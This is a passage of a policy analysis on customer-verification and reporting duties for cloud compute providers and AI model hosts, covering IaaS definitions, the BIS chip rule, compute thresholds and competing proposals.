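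|---|---|---|
| Send prompts to a model the host offers | No | No |
| Fine-tune a model with the host's program | Probably not | No |
| Upload model weights for the host to run | Disputed | Probably not |
| Upload code for the host to run | Yes | Probably not |
| Have a model run code in a sandbox | Yes, read literally | Probably not |
| Rent the machine itself | Yes | Yes |

One view is that a customer who uploads model weights has supplied only data, because weights are a list of numbers that the host's own program uses in its calculations. The software is therefore still predefined. The opposing view is that weights determine nearly everything the system does, so someone who uploads a model trained to write malicious software has chosen its function as surely as someone who uploads a program. A court that relied on the ordinary meaning of "software" could go either way, but Commerce's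 purpose of catching hackers favors counting weights as software.

A sandbox is an isolated space on the provider's machines where a model can write and run programs for the user. Customers can often paste in a program and ask the model to run it. This gives them processing resources for running software that is not predefined, as the 2024 definition requires, and the definition covers even free trials. Many chatbot companies would then be IaaS providers because of a small added feature. The definition has no exception for features incidental to a service, which is how the companies might describe the sandbox. Oddly, a developer could leave the definition by switching off the sandbox, while customers kept full use of a model that might be far more dangerous than the sandbox.

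The definition also treats two quite different businesses alike. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a company that hosts one is mainly selling the use of its chips. A Beijing company that pays for this gets computing power that export controls try to keep from it, so a law about chips has more reason to cover these hosts than developers that host their own closed models. Those developers sell something customers can't get elsewhere, so a law about dangerous models has more reason to cover them.

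### Fine-tuning services

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, often on a customer's examples. Usually the customer uploads data and the provider's program does the training. Such a service is probably not IaaS under either definition unless the customer can also upload a training program. Some services accept a small program that scores the model's answers during training, so they might count as IaaS under the 2024 proposal.

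The same definition also limited the proposal's reports on training runs, because only IaaS providers and their resellers would have filed them. A service that used its own program to fine-tune a model for a foreign customer would therefore not have had to report the job, however large it was.

The definitions that concern models treat fine-tuning differently. California's SB 53 counts fine-tuning operations toward its threshold, so a company that makes small changes to someone else's frontier model may also have to count the operations used to train the original. Under section 744.24, a company outside the listed countries that fine-tunes a model for a Beijing client is training a model for a restricted company. Most such jobs would use far fewer than the 758 H100s that National Law Review calculates would exceed the threshold.

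### Model hosts under section 744.24

Section 744.24 can apply whether or not the customer can install software. Holland & Knight quote BIS's explanation of the rule, which extends the control to a data center whose customer is outside the listed countries but is "providing SI models to a D:5 company" ("SI" is BIS's current term for AI). A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) summarizes this as covering customers that train or supply models for a restricted end user.

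Suppose a host in Warsaw rents 2,000 H100s from a Polish data center and has one subscriber in Beijing. Answering that subscriber's prompts probably counts as "providing" a model, though the phrase is unclear and could mean only handing over the weights. That narrower reading would be strange, because BIS removed its control on exporting the weights of advanced models in the same rule and would then be restricting that transfer again through the chips. BIS also wrote that it wanted to limit running advanced models as well as training them.

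Even on that reading, almost no ordinary host would exceed 12 million TPP if BIS counted only the subscriber's share of the computing, which seems the sensible measure. Until BIS settles this, the data center has a reason to ask the host for a customer list, even though the host may have thousands of customers who pay by card and give only an email address.

### Checks that hosts and developers make voluntarily

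No US rule generally requires a model host to verify the people who send it prompts, but some developers do anyway. In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organizations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before using some of its most advanced models through its programming interface. In September 2025, Anthropic barred customers more than half owned by companies headquartered in places it doesn't serve, such as China. Anthropic's ownership test applies wherever the chips are, whereas section 744.24 leaves out data centers inside the United States.

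These companies also watch for abuse, which the 2024 proposal would not have required of them. To do this, OpenAI by default kept API prompts and answers for up to 30 days in 2025. Anthropic's policy that year allowed it to keep conversations for up to two years if its automated checks had flagged them. Unlike bank records, which show who customers are and what they paid, these logs contain what customers wrote, which makes them more useful to an investigator and more intrusive. Some hosts of open-weight models promise to keep no prompts.

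Developers also publish reports on the misuse they find. In late 2025 Anthropic described how a Chinese state-sponsored group had built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to break into companies and government agencies. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as an example of capabilities that come from what users build around a model. A public report can describe a method without naming a customer, so it avoids most of the conflict with the Stored Communications Act. Unlike a bank's suspicious activity report, it can also warn the public, but the company chooses what to include.

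Voluntary checks are weak because a company can drop them when they drive customers away, and a user rejected by one host can try another that does no checks.

### What cloud companies could detect after training

Two papers from 2026 consider how governments or companies could oversee AI during inference, when people use a trained model. Goemans and colleagues argue that training determines a model's abilities less closely than it once did, because users can give the model more computing time, better tools or restricted data. They cite an experiment in which a small open-weight model matched a much larger reasoning model after researchers gave it a new way to use extra computation on each problem.

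Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the training thresholds in the EU's AI Act and Biden's order impose no duties on inference. For example, a capability that would take 10^26 operations of training might need only 10^24 if the model does more work each time it answers. Tern's 4,000 chips could do 10^24 operations in under nine days. The paper appeared in September, two months before section 744.24, whose limit on computing power applies to running models as well as training them.

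Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and found that fifteen rest on technology already in production at a major provider. This shows that the technology exists, but not that a regulator could rely on it. The rating holds only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have low or medium skill. None of the twenty was adequate against a company with the resources of a state. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five, and was stricter by one step on the other two.

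Goemans and colleagues are more doubtful about what the cloud companies could do. Nine of the eleven work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells cloud services, so they know the industry well but also have an interest in the answer. Of the three methods they discuss, customer identity checks are the most familiar, though they note the objection that such checks conflict with privacy rules. Ansari adds that a customer who rents chips for a long training run is easy to identify, but a model host's customers are harder to identify because it receives huge numbers of small requests, many from other programs.

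The next method is to monitor the content of requests. Where the cloud company serves the model itself, an automated system could scan requests and keep a log only when it was fairly sure it had found a particular misuse, such as work on a pathogen. Where customers rent chips and run their own models, the provider normally can't see the requests. Goemans and colleagues think monitoring these customers might require advances in confidential computing, and they doubt it would be legally or commercially viable at scale even then.

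The remaining method is to look for unusual amounts of computing. It might work for tasks such as searching software for security flaws, which can be misused and benefits from heavy inference. But such a search might not stand out from ordinary use, and it will stand out less as more companies run AI agents all day.

They see the most promise in combining signals. If a content scanner raised an alarm during a jump in computing use, the provider could inspect a few logs, unless the activity fitted the stated purpose of a customer it had already verified. Identity checks would then mainly help clear innocent customers, whereas most proposals use them to find guilty ones. They concede that nobody has yet studied the commercial, technical and legal feasibility in depth.

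The 2024 definition of IaaS covers companies that rent out machines, which would find content monitoring hardest, but leaves out many model hosts, which could do it with existing technology.

### Why some providers fall outside

A host that runs uploaded weights may fall outside the 2024 definition because of how a court reads "software", even though nobody decided that such hosts were harmless. Commerce could fix this by redrafting its unfinished proposal, but BSA's support for excluding software and platform services suggests that part of the industry prefers the current scope.

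Redrafting can't easily close the geographic gaps, because the limits come from the export control statute and from Trump's order, which Congress or the president would have to change. Section 744.24 leaves out data centers in Virginia. A National Law Review article supports this reading by citing BIS's note on customer checks, which refers to the "foreign data center". The 2024 proposal covers data centers in Virginia but probably not an American company's German subsidiary. If Commerce finished the proposal, an American cloud company would have to verify foreign customers of its Virginia data centers and might need a license for Chinese customers of its German ones.

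A company that owns its chips has no customer to identify. When there is a customer, section 744.24 requires a license only if the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a listed country. BIS expects data centers to look into ownership more widely, to prevent companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Suppliers will therefore collect some records on customers that don't need a license. BIS could use what it learns to notify a supplier that a particular shipment needs a license.

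Thresholds leave out small users by design, but what counts as small changes with the hardware. According to National Law Review, exceeding 12 million TPP (total processing performance) takes 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips but only 223 of its newer B300s. A limit fixed in TPP will therefore cover customers with fewer and fewer chips as hardware improves. A limit fixed in training operations will still miss companies that do most of their computing after training.

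When access is sold through a chain of resellers, section 744.24 can cover a user that no one has to record. The control applies to indirect access, so it still covers a restricted company at the end of a chain of four businesses. National Law Review describes the supplier's checks as covering two layers, the data center and its customers. In Tern's case the cloud company's customer is the reseller, so a supplier could collect everything BIS expects and never see Tern's name. If Tern were a Shanghai company, BIS would have to show that the supplier knew about Tern some other way.

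## Proposals for who should be covered, and the objections

Proposals differ on whether Tern Labs' sixty-day rental of 4,000 chips should concern the government. Nearly everyone who has proposed bank-style duties for compute providers wants officials to know who is training the most powerful models. They disagree about how far below that level a provider should start checking customers, and about how to treat companies that train on their own chips.

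### From licensed data centers to a log of every user

Microsoft's *Governing AI*, published in May 2023, proposed that governments license the developers of "highly capable" AI models and the data centers where those models run. Developers could use their own data centers only if those also qualified. Adapting the KYC principle from banking, Microsoft proposed that developers be required to "know the cloud" they used and that, in sensitive cases, cloud operators be required to know the people using the model. It also suggested that operators report computing that looked like a large training run, but left open who should collect which customer data. Microsoft had an interest in this design because it already ran the kind of data center that would earn a license, though it said smaller operators could qualify too.

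Egan and Heim proposed a scheme without licenses later that year. Full checks would apply to any customer whose computing reached the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The provider would identify the customer, its directors and its owners, and ask what the computing was for. It would report only customers that matched a government-defined "high-risk" profile. Their suggested warning signs include being on a US sanctions or export blacklist, having managers affiliated with research institutions in a country of concern, receiving funding from an unclear source, and requesting far more computing than the leading models need. The provider would get warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off a customer that reached 100% before the checks were complete. Egan and Heim thought the scheme could later cover companies that use their own chips, but that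 this would probably require a new presidential order.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed that compute providers protect models from theft, record how much computing each customer uses, and restrict customers that break the rules. Providers would also verify customers' identities and some facts about their work, such as whether a training run passed a reporting threshold. Airlines similarly keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding. Heim and colleagues wanted the United States to extend its planned checks on foreign customers to Americans who train at the largest scale. Verification is limited because a provider can't yet confirm what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a required safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

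*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes the widest coverage, as part of a worldwide system that could halt the training of dangerous AI models. Cloud providers would log all access and usage under each user's identity, refuse large amounts of compute to unverified users, and report suspicious activity to regulators, who would inspect the logs. The scope isn't entirely clear, because one passage limits the identity checks to users above a threshold, while another has providers log everyone, which would include a student with a five-dollar server. The paper also doesn't define suspicious activity, which is the hardest part of a SAR to carry over from banking.

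### What each threshold would have caught

GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. Tern would need about six months on its 4,000 chips to do as much, so Egan and Heim's original scheme would not have covered its sixty-day run. Within two months, in a December 2023 submission to BIS, they supported the higher threshold of 10^26 operations in Biden's new executive order, almost five times GPT-4's total (Heim and Egan, 2023, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*).

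Epoch AI's list of announced large models, which runs only to mid-2025, contains 33 with estimated computation at or above 10^25 operations and 22 more that might belong there. Two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a much less certain 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts at least 324 models above 10^23. Its forecast for 10^26 counts only "notable" models, those that are highly cited, widely used or otherwise significant. The Centre for the Governance of AI published a separate forecast for 10^25, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*.

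| Threshold, in operations | Rent at $2 per H100-hour | Models by mid-2025 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | About $160 million | 2 | About 30 by the start of 2027, over 200 by 2030 |
| 10^25 | About $16 million | 33, and perhaps 22 more | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10^23 | About $160,000 | At least 324 | None |

The forecast for 10^26 may be too high. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. That is hardly more than Grok-3, although training computation for leading language models had been growing about fivefold a year. Either the growth has slowed or developers no longer publish enough for outsiders to estimate it. The second would be an argument for mandatory reports.

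The choice of compute threshold matters less because other limits on coverage exclude so many models. xAI trained Grok-3 on its own chips, while Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google, so a reporting duty at 10^26 that covered only rentals would have applied to only one of the two models, Anthropic's. Commerce's 2024 proposal on cloud customers, which required reports only on foreigners, would have covered neither. Even with a threshold of 10^25, it would have missed the 26 of 33 models that American companies built.

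The number of models is also a poor guide to how many reports cloud companies would file. A customer that keeps 9,300 H100s busy for a year at ordinary utilization passes 10^26 operations whether it trains one large model, trains fifty small ones or runs a popular chatbot. Egan and Heim note that the experiments behind a model can bring a developer's total computation to two to four times that of the final run. Heim and Egan suggest using network traffic to tell these cases apart, partly because a chatbot's traffic may drop at night. A provider that relied on such signs would file fewer reports, but some would be wrong.

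For customers below the threshold, Heim and Egan proposed that providers tell Commerce every six months how much AI compute they had contracted to each region of the world. These totals would not include customers' names, but a jump in small rentals from China could show officials that developers were splitting up their training or moving lesser jobs abroad to free up chips at home.

### Coverage that depends on risk

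Microsoft called a compute threshold the best option available in 2023 but wanted to replace it soon with a test of what a model can do. Such a test would suit developers and model hosts, who can examine a finished model. A company that rents out chips has to decide before training starts whether to check a customer, and at that point nobody knows what the model will be able to do.

Providers could instead be required to report any suspicious customer, however little compute it uses. Calder Analytics, the suspected front company that rented 512 H100s for 24 days, fits Egan and Heim's high-risk profile well, because its engineers logged in from Shanghai and its money came from unexplained sources. But it used only about 3.6 × 10^23 operations, less than a fiftieth of GPT-4's total, so it would have fallen below their threshold. A duty to report suspicious customers would have covered Calder,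 but it would also have required every small provider to investigate the finances of ordinary start-ups, many of which have foreign investors and engineers in several countries.

Banks don't rely on judgment alone either, since their duty to file a suspicious activity report starts at $5,000. Egan and Heim suggested a broadly similar arrangement, with light identity checks on all cloud customers under Trump's 2021 order and full due diligence only above the compute threshold. Calder's provider would then at least have had a verified name on file when the subpoena came.

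Goemans and colleagues (2026) consider two other approaches to risk. One combines identity checks with signs of misuse. The other applies rules to an organization instead of a model or a customer, including registration or authorization for some companies. These rules would cover in-house training, which customer checks miss. The researchers warn that licensing can protect established companies from competitors, and that it works badly once a model's weights are public and nobody in particular is responsible for the model.

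### Customers who go elsewhere

Heim and Egan conceded that strict American rules could drive customers to countries with fewer rules and lead American cloud companies to transfer their foreign data centers to foreign owners. They argued that data-protection laws and network delay over long distances would keep many customers in place for a while, giving the United States time to persuade other governments to adopt similar rules, and that it could also threaten to withhold chips. Heim and colleagues went further, proposing a scheme that would succeed only if many countries adopted it.

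The objection is much stronger against a low threshold than a high one. By Heim and Egan's calculation, a run of 10^26 operations in 60 days takes at least 48,000 H100s, which few foreign clouds could supply. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A customer who needs 100 chips has far more providers to choose from.

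Heim and Egan also saw a benefit in having Chinese customers on American clouds, because a provider can see how much a customer uses and end a rental the same day, while an exporter can't recall a chip. They therefore opposed banning whole countries and would have barred only blacklisted companies, and only above the threshold. BIS's November 2026 rule is stricter, since it covers every company headquartered in a listed country, and it closes some of the places a customer might have moved to. But if those customers turn to Chinese chips in Chinese data centers, American officials will learn less about them than before.

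### What small providers would pay

Financial institutions in the United States and Canada spent an estimated $56.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022. Heim and Egan cite this figure but argue that banks must check every customer, whereas a threshold of 10^26 would affect fewer than a dozen developers, all of whom could afford the paperwork.

The threshold also determines which providers could host a reportable job at all. A company that owns 1,000 H100s would need more than nine years at 34% utilization to perform 10^26 operations, so a law with that threshold could exempt it outright. It could perform 10^25 in about eleven months and 10^23 in less than four days. At a threshold of 10^23, almost every business that rents out AI chips would need a compliance program.

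Developers could hide a large training run by splitting it among exempt providers. Splitting a run of 10^26 operations over three months would take nearly forty providers of that size, and training one model across so many sites used to be impractical because the chips must exchange so much data. That obstacle is shrinking. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work at Google DeepMind that cut the required bandwidth roughly a hundredfold with similar results. Heim and Egan propose private set intersection, a technique in which companies compare encrypted customer lists and learn only which names appear on both. Large providers could use it to find a customer who was near the limit at several of them, but not one who used a different company name each time.

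### Privacy, and reports that nobody reads

Egan and Heim answer the privacy objection by pointing out that providers need only billing data to apply their threshold. But the checks on customers above it are more intrusive. Providers would collect home addresses, dates of birth, nationalities and government ID numbers for owners and key staff. They would also look at senior managers' ties to foreign universities, so a director with a post at a Beijing university could make her company reportable. With a threshold of 10^26, these checks would affect a small number of people at very large companies. The identity logs that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose could affect millions, most of whom would never train a model of any size. Under either proposal, the United States would need to change the Stored Communications Act before providers could send customers' names to the government.

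Compute reports would be unlikely to pile up unread, as most banks' cash reports do, if the threshold were high. Commerce assumed in 2024 that its staff would take 20 hours to review each notification. At that rate, two full-time employees could review 200 reports a year, about the number of models that Epoch forecasts above 10^26 by 2030. But a threshold of 10^23 would cover thousands of ordinary commercial customers, since any company that rents 100 H100s for five weeks would cross it. High-risk reports would be fewer but harder to assess, because officials would have to judge whether an unusual investor or a foreign board member was significant.

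### Cheaper training and heavier use

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that xAI lacked the other companies' improvements in training methods. A developer that can match the leaders with less computation can also stay below a computing threshold that the leaders cross.

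Everyone who proposes a threshold replies that regulators should revise it, but there are reasons both to lower it and to raise it. To keep catching models of a given ability, regulators would have to lower it as training became more efficient. To keep the number of reports manageable, they would have to raise it as chips became cheaper, and Epoch AI warns that a fixed threshold will soon catch a great many models. Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower the threshold whenever a model reached a set level of performance with less computation. Egan and Heim would also allow it to rise if society became better at coping with powerful models. Regulators will have to decide whether to track the most capable developers at any given time, who remain few, or everyone who can build a model above a fixed level of danger, a group that grows every year.

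Thresholds on training miss the harm that people do with finished models. Goemans and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-V3.2, whose weights anyone can download, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text per problem. In June, the best downloadable models were only four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). So even if officials know who trained every leading model, someone unknown to them can soon run one nearly as good on rented chips.

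Goemans and colleagues concede part of the reply, that many of the best-known results with added tools came from models at or near the leading edge. Knowing who trains those models remains useful. Another reply is to limit chips instead of operations, as BIS did in November 2026. Neither reply addresses small-scale misuse. A person who wants help with a pathogen may need one chip for an afternoon, and no computing threshold would single that customer out. Only a host that can see the requests has much chance of noticing.

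### What each camp puts first

Four considerations recur in these arguments: how much a business can see, whether it can act on what it sees, what the duty costs, and how easily a customer can go elsewhere. Few of the people making the arguments rank these considerations openly, so the rankings in the table are inferred from what they propose.

| Camp | Puts first | Willing to give up | Would cover |
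|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in 2023 | Ability to act | Low cost of entry | Data centers that run the strongest models |
| Egan, Heim and their co-authors | Visibility at low cost | Smaller models and most misuse | Providers to the largest users, perhaps including in-house ones |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Ability to halt training worldwide | Low cost and some privacy | Large cloud providers in every country |
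| Trade groups and ITIF | Cost, and customers who can leave | Records on most customers | Ideally only careless providers |

The trade groups and ITIF rank visibility low partly because they doubt that identity checks would expose serious attackers. A year of records from a few large providers could narrow this factual disagreement by showing how often a verified name led investigators to a real person. Microsoft and Al Ramiah and colleagues disagree with Egan and Heim more about aims than facts. Someone who expects that a training run will have to be stopped wants every provider ready to do it, while someone who mainly wants early warning can accept a lighter duty on fewer companies.

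No kind of business does well on all four considerations. A large cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses and can switch them off, and a customer training at the largest scale has few alternatives. A model host can see even more and can block a user in seconds, but the user can often find a similar downloadable model elsewhere. A data-center landlord could cut the power to a cluster but may know almost nothing about the work done on it. A developer with its own chips knows everything about its own training, but no provider is there to report it or turn off the machines.
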